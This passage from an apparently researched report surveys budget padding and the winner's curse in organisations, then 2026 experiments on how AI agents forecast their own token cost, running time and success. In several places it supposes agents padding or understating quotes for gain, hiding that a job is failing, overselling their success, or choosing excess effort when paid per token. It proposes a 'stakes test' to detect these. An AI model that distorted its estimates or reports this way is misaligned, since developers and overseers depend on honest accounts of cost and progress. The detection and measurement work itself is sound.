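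Flyvbjerg's later work considers optimism as well as deception as an explanation for inaccurate forecasts. Sightline reproduces his diagram in which deception becomes more likely as the political stakes rise, but the diagram illustrates his idea, not data. In *From Nobel Prize to project management*, Flyvbjerg recommends reference class forecasting, which replaces the planner's own analysis with the actual results of similar past projects. He describes its use for a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The method works without anyone having to judge the planner's motives, provided that the past projects really are similar.

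Honest estimates can also lead to overruns because of the winner's curse, as Eliasson and Fosgerau argued about transport projects in 2013. Suppose ten projects would each cost 100 million dollars, and planners estimate the costs honestly and without optimism. Their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 million. If the government builds the project with the lowest estimate, that estimate will average about 69 million, and the project will overrun by about 45%. With only three projects to choose from, the overrun would still be about 20%.

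To test this explanation, researchers would need to know whether the rejected projects' estimates were too high, but governments don't build rejected projects. Selection and deception can also combine. In *Misrepresentation Drives Projects*, Flyvbjerg complains that worthwhile projects lose out to projects that are better misrepresented. A government that picks the most attractive figures would therefore favour lies as well as accidental errors that make a project look better.

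The claim that error cannot explain the underestimates therefore goes too far. The data on the 258 projects rule out errors that are equally likely in both directions and have no influence on what gets built, but not sincere optimism or honest errors that helped a project win approval. Whatever the cause, a developer who chooses among AI agents by their quotes should expect the winning quote to be too low.

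### When the estimate changes the work

Large infrastructure projects happen once, so nobody can see what the same tunnel would have cost under a different estimate. In the 1980s Abdel-Hamid and Madnick avoided this problem for software by simulating a project on a computer. In their model, managers hire staff and programmers speed up or slow down depending on how the work compares with the schedule. This let them run the same project repeatedly, changing only the initial estimate.

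A higher estimate produced a more expensive project, because people under less pressure spent more of their time on other things. But the higher estimate could also be closer to the final cost. For example, an estimate of 100 days might lead to a project that takes 130, and a padded estimate of 150 to one that takes 160. The padded estimate is off by 10 days instead of 30, but the customer pays for 30 more days of work. Abdel-Hamid concluded that a different estimate creates a different project, and that a more accurate estimate isn't necessarily a better one. This result depends on the model's assumptions about how people respond to pressure, though the behaviour of the store managers Anderson and colleagues studied is at least consistent with those assumptions.

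Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's 2012 review of research on time predictions covers anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a figure they have just heard. A customer who mentions hoping to finish in two weeks may therefore get a lower estimate even from a programmer who has no wish to please. In real bidding, the customer's figure is also a clue to which price will win, so a low bid could result from anchoring or from trying to win the contract. Jørgensen has also studied the winner's curse in bidding for software contracts.

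Work can expand to fill a generous time estimate, an effect known as Parkinson's law. Programmers can also meet a tight estimate by leaving out tests or delivering something simpler. In both cases the final number of hours comes close to the estimate, and only someone who examines the work can tell how the estimate affected it.

### What the accounts leave out

Company accounts record the gap between a budget and the result as a single figure, which Ito divides into estimation error, slack and real inefficiency. Suppose a department budgets 100,000 dollars and spends 90,000. It may have padded the budget by 10,000, been lucky with prices, or found a cheaper way to work. If it spends the whole 100,000, it may have needed all the money or wasted some of it.

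Researchers who measure budget slack from accounts usually detect only part of it. Leavins looked for overhead costs that grew faster than profits, which can reveal padding only if the department spends it. Davila and Wouters measured how far costs came in under budget, which misses any padding the department spends. The two measures could give opposite results for a manager who pads the budget by the same amount every year.

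Managers do spend some of their leftover budget, and they spend it badly. Chicago Booth's *How the Budgeting Tail Wags the Corporate Dog* describes research by Décaire and Sosyura on advertising projects that managers paid for with leftover money in the last month of the budget year. These projects brought in 62% less revenue than projects the same manager led earlier in the year. Comparing each manager with themselves removes differences in ability, and the effect was stronger where monitoring was lax. But leftover money doesn't prove that a manager padded the request, since an honest budget also leaves a surplus in a lucky year.

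The stakes test requires changing the stakes of an estimate while keeping everything else the same, which organisations rarely do. The retailer introduced its bonus at the same time as a new way of setting goals, and governments don't ask planners for a second estimate that won't affect approval. Comparing different people can help, as it did with the managers far from retirement, but the results may have other explanations.

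### Taking the target out of the pay

Jensen thinks companies should keep their budgets but stop using them to decide bonuses and promotions. In a typical bonus plan, a manager gets no bonus below about 80% of the target, a lump sum on reaching that level, and a rising bonus above it up to a cap at about 120%. A manager just short of the lower limit has a reason to bring sales forward from next year. A manager who can't reach it, or who has already reached the cap, does better to push sales into next year.

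Jensen describes a heavy-equipment maker whose managers shipped unfinished machines from England to the Netherlands so they could book the sales in time for their bonuses. They then finished the machines, at great expense, in a warehouse near the customer. At a large beverage company, a regional sales chief forecast low demand for a holiday quarter so that the forecast would be easy to beat, and insisted that it was accurate. The operations staff believed the forecast, and the region ran out of its main product.

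He proposes making pay linear, with a fixed amount for each unit of performance regardless of the target. Even a smooth pay curve could reward managers for shifting results between years. If a manager gets $12,000 for hitting the budget exactly, $10,000 for 80% of it and $20,000 for 120%, the manager earns $24,000 for two years on budget but $30,000 for a year at 80% followed by one at 120%, though total performance is the same. Linear pay would give the manager the same total either way.

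Jensen estimates that solving the problem could raise productivity by 50–100% where such plans exist. His estimate rests largely on the records of Donald Roy, who worked in a machine shop for almost a year. Roy secretly noted how he and his colleagues held back, and calculated that output could rise by between 33% and 150%. Jensen acknowledges that no good estimates exist for the wider economy, and records from one workshop are very weak evidence for such a large estimate.

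Straight-line pay removes one reason to lie in the budget, but gives managers no reason to forecast carefully, a weakness it shares with the output-only pay that Weitzman considered. Managers also pad budgets to get more resources and to guard against later cuts, according to Ito, and a manager on straight-line pay still benefits from a larger budget if it helps produce better results. Straight-line pay would not change the behaviour of planners who understate costs to get a project approved, because the reward they want is the project itself.

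Jensen recognises some of the other difficulties. Managers whose pay follows a straight line can still lie about their results, so companies need good controls. He also cites research by Schweitzer and colleagues in which people cheated for the satisfaction of reaching a goal, even with no money at stake. Promotions must not depend on the target either, which is hard to guarantee when the superior who decides on them remembers what each manager promised.

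Pay for measured results can also draw effort away from work that nobody measures, whether or not the formula contains a target. Zeitz (2010), in *Short-Run Incentives and Myopic Behavior*, studied 977 state-owned Chinese iron and steel firms after the government introduced bonuses in 1978. Productivity rose slightly at first, but Zeitz estimates that by 1988 it was 0.16 to 0.45 log points (roughly 15% to 36%) lower than it would otherwise have been. One firm, Handan Steel, stopped building a rolling mill and sold the construction materials to meet its monthly profit and sales targets. The provincial authorities had set those targets, so padding played no part in the decision. Pay that rose in a straight line with results would have removed the jump in pay at the target, but Handan's workers would still have earned more that year by selling the materials than by finishing the mill.

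## How well AI agents forecast their own time and cost

A researcher can ask an AI agent for an estimate and then ignore it, which a company can hardly do with its managers' budgets. Several groups collected such estimates in 2026, and their results give a baseline for the stakes test.

### Tokens before the work starts

Bai and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from public software projects, each with tests that check the fix. Each model attempted every repair four times in the same harness. In separate sessions, the same agents estimated how many tokens each repair would take. They could open files and run the existing tests but were told not to fix anything. They had to break the estimate down by phase, from the first reading to the final cleanup.

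The forecasts predicted actual use only weakly. The highest correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, which means the forecasts accounted for about 15% of the variation in that use. Experts' ratings of how long each repair would take a human developer were also weak predictors of token use.

Chance explains part of this. Among four runs on the same task, the one that used the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the one that used the fewest. But average token use also varied between tasks, by about 7 million tokens from lowest to highest, so a good forecaster still had large differences to predict.

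All eight models' forecasts were too low, especially for input. In an agent's work, input grows in an unintuitive way, because the harness sends the whole history back to the model at every call. Suppose the date repair starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each call adds 2,000 more. The total input over *n* calls is

$$10{,}000\,n + 2{,}000\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

Ten calls use 190,000 input tokens, and twenty use 580,000. An agent that expects ten calls but needs twenty will forecast about a third of the tokens it uses. One that counts each file once and leaves out the rereading will underestimate by much more. Bai and colleagues did not test whether agents make these mistakes, but either one would produce the pattern they found.

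The prompt's wording may also contribute. It asked what it would cost to complete the task, so an agent that takes it literally estimates the cost of a successful repair and leaves out the extra tokens it would use if it got stuck. Agents often use the most tokens when they fail. Kimi K2 used about 2 million more tokens on the repairs that no model solved than on those that every model solved.

The prompt also included a worked example with a forecast of 1.27 million tokens, which could have biased the agents' forecasts towards that number. Without the example, most models no longer followed the instructions reliably. The two that still did, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, underestimated even more, and their correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21. So the example didn't cause the low forecasts, but it did change them considerably, and a comparison of forecasts with and without stakes needs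 to use the same example in both.

A token forecast doesn't convert directly into dollars, because providers charge much less for input that the model has already processed. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an output token cost roughly 80 times as much as a token of this reused input. Reused input was still the largest part of the bill, so agents that overlook it will underestimate the dollar cost as well as the token count, though not by the same factor.

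Forecasting can itself use many tokens. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens on the estimate as on the repair. GPT-5.2 used less than 6% as many on the estimate as on the repair, and it forecast about as well as most of the other models.

### Remaining cost during a run

An agent halfway through a repair has seen the code and some test results, so it ought to forecast better than one that has only looked around. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BAGEN* by replaying recorded runs. They let an agent do a job without a budget and logged the cost of every turn. Then, for every turn except the last, they showed the same model the record up to that turn, with a summary of the spending so far, and asked how much more the job would need. The model had to give a range or say that the job could no longer succeed within the budget.

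Suppose the date repair cost $2.00 in total, $0.40 of it in the first three turns. The agent sees those three turns and might estimate that the rest will cost between $0.60 and $1.00. The rest cost $1.60, so the agent's range is too low.

Lin and colleagues asked for estimates while replaying finished runs, because asking during a run would have added the cost of estimating to the cost of the job. Replay also prevents the agent from adjusting its work to match its forecast.

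Researchers tested five models on four kinds of task: the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, questions that require web-style searches, software repairs, and a simulated company that has to manage money, time and warehouse space. In all 20 combinations of model and task, when a forecast range missed the actual value, it was more often too low than too high. Overestimates became more common as runs progressed but remained less common than underestimates. The simulated company's budgets were not in tokens, so the tokens used in rereading can't fully explain the low forecasts.

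The ranges also missed the true remaining cost most of the time. On successful software repairs, they contained it between 6.5% and 44.3% of the time, depending on the model. Models that were better at the tasks were not reliably better at forecasting. On the search questions, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 75.8% and its ranges were right 23.1% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 71.1% and its ranges were right 36.5% of the time.

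Seeing more of a run did not reliably improve the agents' forecasts. Gemini 3.1 Pro's judgements of whether a Sokoban puzzle was still solvable were much better over the whole run than at the first turn, but Qwen3-235B got worse at making the same judgement about software repairs.

Agents were especially slow to recognise failure. In runs that failed, they still rated the job as feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and this share dropped sharply only in the last fifth. An agent that wanted to keep a contract would also insist that success was still possible, but agents in a replay have no contract to keep. Late warnings alone therefore don't show that an agent is hiding bad news.

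The warnings that agents did give were useful. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping each run when the agent first declared the task impossible would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. It would have saved almost nothing on the search questions, because those runs ended before the agent gave any warning.

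### Running time

Estimates of running time, by contrast, are usually too high. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models how many seconds they would need for 68 short tasks, such as writing a function or summarising a document, and then timed them. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the actual duration and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. The other two, the small open models OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, had median estimates of 0.55 and 0.78 times the actual duration, and their estimates had no significant relation to it.

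The models lack the information they need to forecast well. Their training data includes a lot about how long tasks take people, but the prompt doesn't include how fast the models themselves run. In Garikaparthi's example, generating the same 200 tokens of code takes 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 seconds through an online service and 20 seconds on a home computer.

When Garikaparthi raised GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to high, the model's median overestimate of its own time fell from 7.8 times to 3.8 times. The forecasts improved mainly because the model became slower, which brought its actual times closer to its already long forecasts.

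Garikaparthi also asked models which of two tasks would take longer. They were almost always right about randomly chosen pairs, whose durations often differed by a factor of two to four. GPT-5 got only 2 of 11 right when the pairs were chosen so that the task labelled harder finished sooner. Garikaparthi takes this as evidence that the model relies on apparent difficulty rather than knowledge of its own speed. That is plausible, but the test is severe, because some of these pairs differed by a tenth of a second and all were deliberately chosen to make difficulty, a sensible clue, misleading.

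Results were mixed on six longer tasks that used tools. GPT-5 overestimated its time on all six, finishing each in 41 to 75 seconds after forecasting 5.9 to 26 times as long. GPT-4o ran for about ten minutes on four of the tasks and had underestimated three of those. The lengths of these four runs were within seven seconds of each other, which suggests that a time limit stopped them. GPT-4o may therefore have been stuck, rather than working on tasks that needed that long.

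Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested newer agents on jobs that take minutes or hours. For each of 222 tasks, they asked each agent how many minutes it would need, then had it do the task in a separate session with no time limit. The agents ran in their makers' own harnesses, Claude Code for Fable 5.1 and Codex for the other two.

| Agent | Median running time | Median forecast | Forecasts that were too high | Average ratio of forecast to running time |
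|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 minutes | 15 minutes | 83% | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 66% | 1.4 |
| Fable 5.1 | 13 minutes | 15 minutes | 63% | 1.3 |

All three agents had the same median forecast, although Sol typically finished in less than half of Fable's time. The agents seem to have estimated the length of the tasks similarly, and Sol's forecasts were worst because Sol was fastest. The ratios in the last column are geometric means, so a forecast of double the true time and a forecast of half cancel out. Individual forecasts were off by more than these ratios, typically by a factor of 2.6 for Fable, 2.9 for Astra and 3.8 for Sol.

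For all three agents, a job that took ten times as long got a forecast roughly eight to thirteen times as long. Earlier models were much worse at matching their forecasts to the length of the task. In a preliminary study, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had to rebuild existing programs from scratch. Neither could tell a short job from a long one, and both usually predicted about an hour and a half, whatever the program. Opus looked well calibrated because it took 85 minutes on average, while GPT-5.5 took 17.5 and looked as if it were padding its forecasts.

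In another preliminary test, giving agents more information did not consistently make their forecasts more accurate either. Opus 5 and Sol received the task alone, the task with its documentation, or access to a working copy of the program. Sol's forecasts became longer with each addition.

### Whose time the agent estimates

Agents' forecasts may be long because agents repeat what they have read about how long tasks take people. If so, an agent should give the same answer whether the question is about itself or a human. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested this in 4,100 fresh sessions with Fable 5 and Sol, changing only whether the question asked how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional".

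Fable's estimates for a human were about four times as long as its estimates for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long, so the agents weren't simply repeating human durations. The gap was largest for rebuilding LuaJIT, a fast engine for the programming language Lua. Fable estimated 8 hours for itself and 4,000 for a human professional.

The agents may still start from human durations and shorten them too little. On short tasks, neither agent expected to be faster than a person, while on long ones they expected to be about ten times as fast. An agent that makes no allowance for its speed on short tasks will overestimate those the most, and both agents' forecasts were more accurate on longer tasks. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because changing the wording of the question can show only that the answer depends on who is named, not how the model arrives at the number.

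The researchers also made changes that should not affect the forecasts. Replacing "complete" with "finish" raised or lowered them by around 10%. A 10% rise after adding a sentence about a bonus would therefore be no larger than the effect of changing a verb.

### Estimates after the work is done

Agents are much better at saying how long a finished job took, provided they can look for clues. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked the three newer agents about their own completed runs on 23 tasks, removing information in stages. The answers were almost exact when the agents had a tool that reported the elapsed time. They were nearly as good without that tool, and then without any tools, because the session record contains many timestamps, file dates and messages such as "Finished in 2.34s".

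The estimates became much worse when the researchers removed these clues. Sol's typical error grew from a factor of 1.07 to a factor of 5.4, which for a ten-minute run means an estimate of either 54 minutes or less than 2. Fable and Astra were typically off by a factor of about 2.6. Astra at first gave no number in 29 of 46 cases, which may have been the most honest answer available. The researchers then asked it again for its best guess.

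The stripped records lacked the model's private reasoning as well as the clock readings, which complicates the result. Ten of the 23 tasks were science questions, where an agent spends most of its time reasoning, so removing the reasoning removed most of the visible work. Without these questions, the typical errors were only 1.4 to 2.0. Garikaparthi's models, which had no access to a clock, estimated badly even when they had access to their own output. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds on average for answers that had taken 8 seconds, and 30 seconds for runs that had taken ten minutes.

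A developer can often estimate an agent's running time as well by counting the events in the run's record as by asking the agent. In a preliminary study of 200 runs each in Claude Code and Codex, the event count had a correlation of 0.91 with running time in Claude Code, compared with 0.86 for the agents' own reports. In Codex, the correlations were 0.52 and 0.48. The agents' reports may contain information that the event count misses, but these correlations don't show that they do.

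### Forecasts from outside the agent

The simplest outside forecast assumes that spending will continue at its current rate. If the simulated company in Lin and colleagues' experiment has spent 30,000 dollars after 3 of its 12 turns, this rule predicts another 90,000. The agents usually forecast the remaining use of warehouse space better than the rule did, especially early on, but the rule often forecast spending as well as they did. Applying the rule requires knowing how many turns remain, and that number is fixed in advance in the simulation but not in a software repair.

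In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) built a predictor that learns from records of past runs and makes predictions without querying a language model. Before a job starts, it uses features such as the task description and the length of the request. During the job, it also uses information from the current run, such as the size of the last call, the steps left on the agent's to-do list and the number of calls without progress.

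To account for rereading, the predictor divides a run into stages and forecasts how many calls each stage will make and how much text it will add to the history. If the first stage adds 20,000 tokens and the next makes 15 calls, those calls will use 300,000 extra input tokens to reread that text. Adding these to the tokens each stage would use on its own gives the total for both.

These are the average errors for GPT-5.4 on software repairs. The "during the run" figures are for the tokens remaining after each call.

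| Forecaster | Error before the start | Error during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Median of past runs | 179,000 tokens | 130,000 tokens |
| The agent itself | 152,000 tokens | 126,000 tokens |
| TokenCast | 144,000 tokens | 80,000 tokens |

Inspecting the code before starting gave the agent's forecasts a 15% lower error than always guessing the median of past runs. During the run, that advantage shrank to 3%, although the agent could see everything it had done. TokenCast made far better use of similar evidence.

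The same pattern held across six models and four sets of tasks when Ouyang and colleagues compared TokenCast with the agents' own forecasts and three other methods. On average, TokenCast's error was 2.2% higher than that of the best competitor in each case before the run started, and 27.8% lower during the run. Picking the best of four competitors afterwards sets a demanding standard, so the 2.2% figure doesn't mean that agents forecast better than TokenCast before they begin.

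The agents were also overconfident. The ranges they gave before starting were meant to contain the true cost 90% of the time but did so only 52.7% of the time, compared with 82.0% for TokenCast. However, TokenCast's ranges were about twice as wide, and the researchers had adjusted them using past runs. A developer with the same records could widen the agents' ranges too.

The agent still forecasts its remaining cost better than TokenCast on unfamiliar work. When Ouyang and colleagues moved TokenCast to a new kind of task without retraining it, its error was 1.47 times the agent's. After it had learned from 20 of the new tasks, the ratio fell to 0.85. An agent's private information about its costs is therefore limited. A developer with a few dozen records of similar jobs can check the agent's quote against them, but a developer with a new kind of job depends much more on the agent's honesty.

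### Choosing how hard to think

Many models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before acting. To choose the right setting, an agent has to forecast how much work a task needs. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this choice matters by running eight models at different settings on the same tasks.

Setting a model's reasoning effort too high or too low can raise its cost. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. For GPT-5.6 Sol on one set of software tasks, the average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24 with no gain in success. In one comparison, on tasks it always solved, GPT-5.6 Luna made 21.5 calls on average with reasoning switched off, instead of 5.4, and cost 4.6 times as much as at low effort, mainly because of rereading.

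Sun and colleagues let models choose an effort setting from the task description and compared the results with fixed settings, random choice and the best choice in hindsight. They concluded that models can't reliably choose their own effort this way. It worked better to start at the lowest setting and move up only when a check showed that the attempt had failed. This approach solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest setting, for every model and set of tasks, and cost less for most of the proprietary models.

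The rule has an advantage over the models because it uses the result of each attempt to decide on the next. It is also no use for jobs that are hard to check. Which setting works best is partly luck. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 terminal tasks at its high setting but 73 at the next one up, where it solved five new tasks and failed eight that it had solved at the lower setting. Each task ran only once per setting.

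An agent whose seller charges by the token would have a reason to choose more effort than a task needs. These results show that poor judgement can also lead to that choice, so a customer can't tell the cause from the bill alone.

### Why time runs high and tokens run low

Agents expect a job to take longer than it does but use fewer tokens. Both errors can occur together because an agent can underestimate both the amount of work and its own speed. Suppose the date repair needs twenty calls of 30 seconds each, or ten minutes. An agent that expects only ten calls, but thinks each takes 90 seconds, forecasts 15 minutes. Its time estimate is 50% too high, while its forecast of 190,000 input tokens is about a third of the 580,000 it will use.

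The errors in time and cost estimates probably have different sources. Agents seem to draw on the large amount people have written about how long work takes them, without fully allowing for their own speed. They have far less to draw on about tokens, and an agent that reads a file is charged for it again at every later step, which doesn't happen when a person reads one.

None of these experiments collected both figures from the same agent on the same job, so the contrast comes from comparing different models, tasks and prompts. It also has exceptions, since small open models underestimated their time and more than a third of Fable 5.1's time forecasts were at or below the actual time.

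Even so, if Sol quotes 45 minutes for a job that takes 15, that isn't by itself evidence of padding, because Sol makes the same error when nothing is at stake. A developer who suspects padding needs to run the stakes test.

Checking whether the quotes have become more accurate could even mislead her. Sol's time estimates are normally about three times too high, so if it cut them by two thirds to win contracts, they would be about right on average. An agent that doubled its token estimates to get a larger budget might also become more accurate. In both cases, the agent's record would look better even though it had distorted its estimates for gain.

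## How well AI agents forecast their own success

Suppose two agents attempt the same ten repairs, and each succeeds on five. Agent A gives every repair a 50% chance. Agent B gives five repairs an 80% chance and fixes four of them, and gives the other five a 20% chance and fixes one. Both agents are perfectly calibrated, because their stated probabilities match how often the repairs work, but only Agent B's forecasts help a developer decide which repairs to review.

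Agent B is better at discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to tasks that succeed than to tasks that fail. Researchers usually measure this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Agent A's AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing, and Agent B's is 0.8. The Brier score, which reflects both calibration and discrimination, is 0.25 for Agent A and 0.16 for Agent B.

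A third agent, Agent C, might forecast 95% wherever Agent B forecasts 80%, and 70% wherever Agent B forecasts 20%. Agent C would be badly overconfident, but its AUROC would still be 0.8. A developer with records of Agent C's past work could correct its forecasts, but no correction would make Agent A's informative.

### Before, during and after a repair

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks that often require changes to several files. GPT-5.2-Codex completed 35% of them, Claude Opus 4.5 27% and Gemini 3 Pro 22%. A second copy of each model estimated the chance of success. Before the work began, it could read the task and the code but could not run or change anything. Afterwards, it could also read the finished patch. In a variant of this review, the researchers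 told it to look for bugs first.

| Model | Overestimate before (points) | Overestimate after | Overestimate after bug hunt | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after bug hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35 | 39 | 26 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77 | 55 | 40 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 20 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Gemini gave its finished patches an average 77% chance of working, but only 22% worked. Its forecasts before starting averaged 99%, so they could show almost no difference between tasks in the chance of success. Gemini was no less confident here than on the much easier repairs in Fradkin and Krishnan's test.

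For all three models, forecasts made before the work distinguished successes from failures slightly better than ordinary reviews made after it, even though the reviewer had the same information plus the patch. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch anchors the reviewer, which then gives too little weight to how hard the task is. One task was to add a dark-mode option to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work, the model estimated a 45% chance of success, because the agent would need the exact name of a setting in the underlying browser engine. After the model read a tidy-looking patch, which in fact failed, its estimate was 82%.

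One example can't establish the explanation, and the effect itself is uncertain. None of the differences is statistically significant, and chance alone would make all three models differ in the same direction one time in four.

The evidence is clearer that both kinds of forecast are poor. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a trained predictor that reached an AUROC of 0.79 on SWE-bench Verified using only the problem statement. The tasks differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a task description contains more information about the outcome than these models used.

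Kaddour and colleagues also collected estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each run. Confidence fell as the work went on, but about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. Claude's average dropped from 58% to 17%, which is below its real success rate, although it later gave the finished patches an average of 61%. Halfway through, its average was 37%, only 10 points too high, so Claude would have seemed fairly well calibrated to anyone who looked only at the average. But its AUROC was 0.52, which means its forecasts contained almost no information about which runs would succeed.

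### What the bug hunt changed

All three models overestimated success less when they looked for bugs. In one case, a patch that failed had added a single line to fetch an extra field from the catalogue of Open Library, an online library. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs gave it 25%, because it noticed that later code would leave the field out of the output.

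A lower average can also come from general pessimism. GPT lowered its estimates by 11 points on patches that worked and 12 on patches that failed, so the bug hunt did not help it tell them apart. Correcting the estimates from GPT's ordinary reviews with a simple formula fitted to the results calibrated them far better than the bug hunt did. But those estimates barely separated working patches from failing ones, so the corrected estimates would nearly all be close to 35%, much like Agent A's constant 50%.

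The other two models lowered their estimates more for failed patches than for working ones, Claude by 16 points versus 8 and Gemini by 18 versus 5. They seem to have detected real faults, though neither difference is statistically significant. The extra scrutiny raised the cost of a review from about 23 cents to 52.

Asking several models does not make the forecast reliable. Before the work began, all three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether a task was more likely to succeed or fail, but only 13% of those shared forecasts were right.

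The researchers also used 25 tasks to test whether models favour their own work. On average, GPT gave its own patches a 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%. Both models rated GPT's patches higher, possibly because they were better, as GPT completed more of the tasks in the main experiment. Both were also overconfident about the other company's patches, so favouring their own work can't fully explain their overconfidence.

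### Accepting and refusing paid work

In the first experiment of *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut asked GPT, Claude and Llama models for their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python problems. They switched off hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't solve the problem before forecasting. Every model was overconfident, although the prompt described failure as a very costly mistake. Most were better than chance at telling the problems they would solve from those they would fail. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident than the weaker ones, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

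Barkan and colleagues then turned the problems into contracts that paid a dollar for a correct solution and charged a dollar for a wrong one. Each model received nine contracts in a row. For each one, it stated its chance of success, accepted or refused, and learned the result if it had accepted. The researchers chose the problems so that each model could solve half of them. A model that accepted every contract would break even, and one that accepted only the problems it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

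Under these terms, Agent B would earn 3 dollars on the ten repairs from the start of this section, because it would accept only the five it rates at 80%. Agent C would accept all ten, since it rates each above 50%, and would earn nothing. It could also earn 3 dollars if it accepted only the repairs it rates at 95%.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's stated chances of success fell only modestly as it gained experience, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts and earned roughly nothing. The models whose profits improved most, the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, had become choosier without becoming much better at telling which problems they could solve. After eight contracts, every model still expected to succeed on more than half of the problems.

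To find out whether the models' decisions matched their forecasts, Barkan and colleagues grouped the contracts by how much the model had earned so far. In each group they looked for the cutoff in stated confidence that best separated accepted contracts from refused ones. Nearly all decisions fell on the expected side of it. At the cutoff *p*, a model with earnings *w* should be indifferent between accepting and refusing, so if *u* is the value it places on its earnings,

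$$p\,[u(w+1) - u(w)] = (1-p)\,[u(w) - u(w-1)]$$

A model that accepts only when it estimates its chance of success at above 70% therefore behaves as if losing a dollar were 2.3 times as bad as gaining one is good. All the models were cautious in this sense. The evidence that they decided sensibly is that they kept to their cutoffs. Barkan and colleagues also found that every model valued higher earnings more, as a rational decision maker should, but the equation guarantees this result for any cutoff between 0 and 100%.

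The models lost money mainly because their forecasts were wrong, which suggests mistaken beliefs more than bad decisions. This is also evidence against deliberate overselling, because a model that said 80% but privately expected to fail could have refused the contract and kept its dollar.

This evidence has weaknesses. The models gave the forecast and the decision in a single reply, so they may have picked a decision to match the number they had just written. A cutoff also easily fits the decisions of a model that accepts almost everything. The payoffs never changed, so the experiment can't show whether a model would raise its cutoff when failure was penalized more heavily, which several models did not do in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*

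### Confidence during long jobs

In their last experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked ten models for a new forecast after every step of a software repair. The researchers told the models in the prompt that they were being judged on the accuracy of their forecasts, not on the repairs, yet all ten were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on repairs they would complete and slowly on those they would fail, so they got better at telling the two apart at first and then got worse. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others.

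In Kaddour and colleagues' runs, by contrast, confidence fell. One difference is that they had a fresh copy of the model read the record, while Barkan and colleagues questioned the agent doing the work. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that an agent committed to an action tends to justify it instead of criticizing it. That would fit the contrast, though the models and tasks also differed. It can't explain why Gemini forecast 99% before any work had begun.

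Agents that search the web for answers judge their work much better at the end than halfway through. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five models answer difficult questions and state their confidence at every step. The average AUROC was 0.85 at the end but no more than 0.60 halfway through. The researchers attribute the difference to agents often abandoning one line of search for another, which happened in 87% of runs on one set of questions. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches, but its doubts about those searches no longer mattered once a new combination of clues led it to the right man.

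Final confidence works much better here than for Kaddour and colleagues' patches, but the reason is not settled. One plausible reason is that an agent can check a candidate answer against every clue in the question, while a patch can look right and still fail a test the agent never sees. The patch reviewers also couldn't run any code.

Even with feedback, agents can still misjudge their success. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had eight models control a simulated person doing household tasks, and sometimes made an action fail or an object drop. The models expected almost complete success beforehand, and their judgements afterwards were more accurate but still too high. In one run, the character dropped a piece of bread, which lay in view on the floor, but the model concluded from the empty hand that the character had eaten it. Lin and colleagues' agents were also slow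 to recognize that a job was failing.

### Scores for finished work

The newest models still overrate their work on long jobs. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, on 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours, such as designing an electric aircraft. The agents had example cases to work with but were graded on hidden ones. Afterwards each model read the log of its run and forecast its score. All fourteen forecast too high, by 21 points on average. The ranges they gave were meant to contain the score 80% of the time but did so only 55%.

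Much of the error came from the agents trusting the provided examples too much. Their work scored 18 points lower on hidden cases than on the examples where the researchers could compare the two, but the agents expected a drop of only 5.5. This resembles the winner's curse, because an agent that keeps whichever version scores best on the examples will sometimes keep one that fits them by chance. In half of the runs, the agents mentioned a risk that their work would not generalize, but their forecasts for those runs were just as inflated as for the others.

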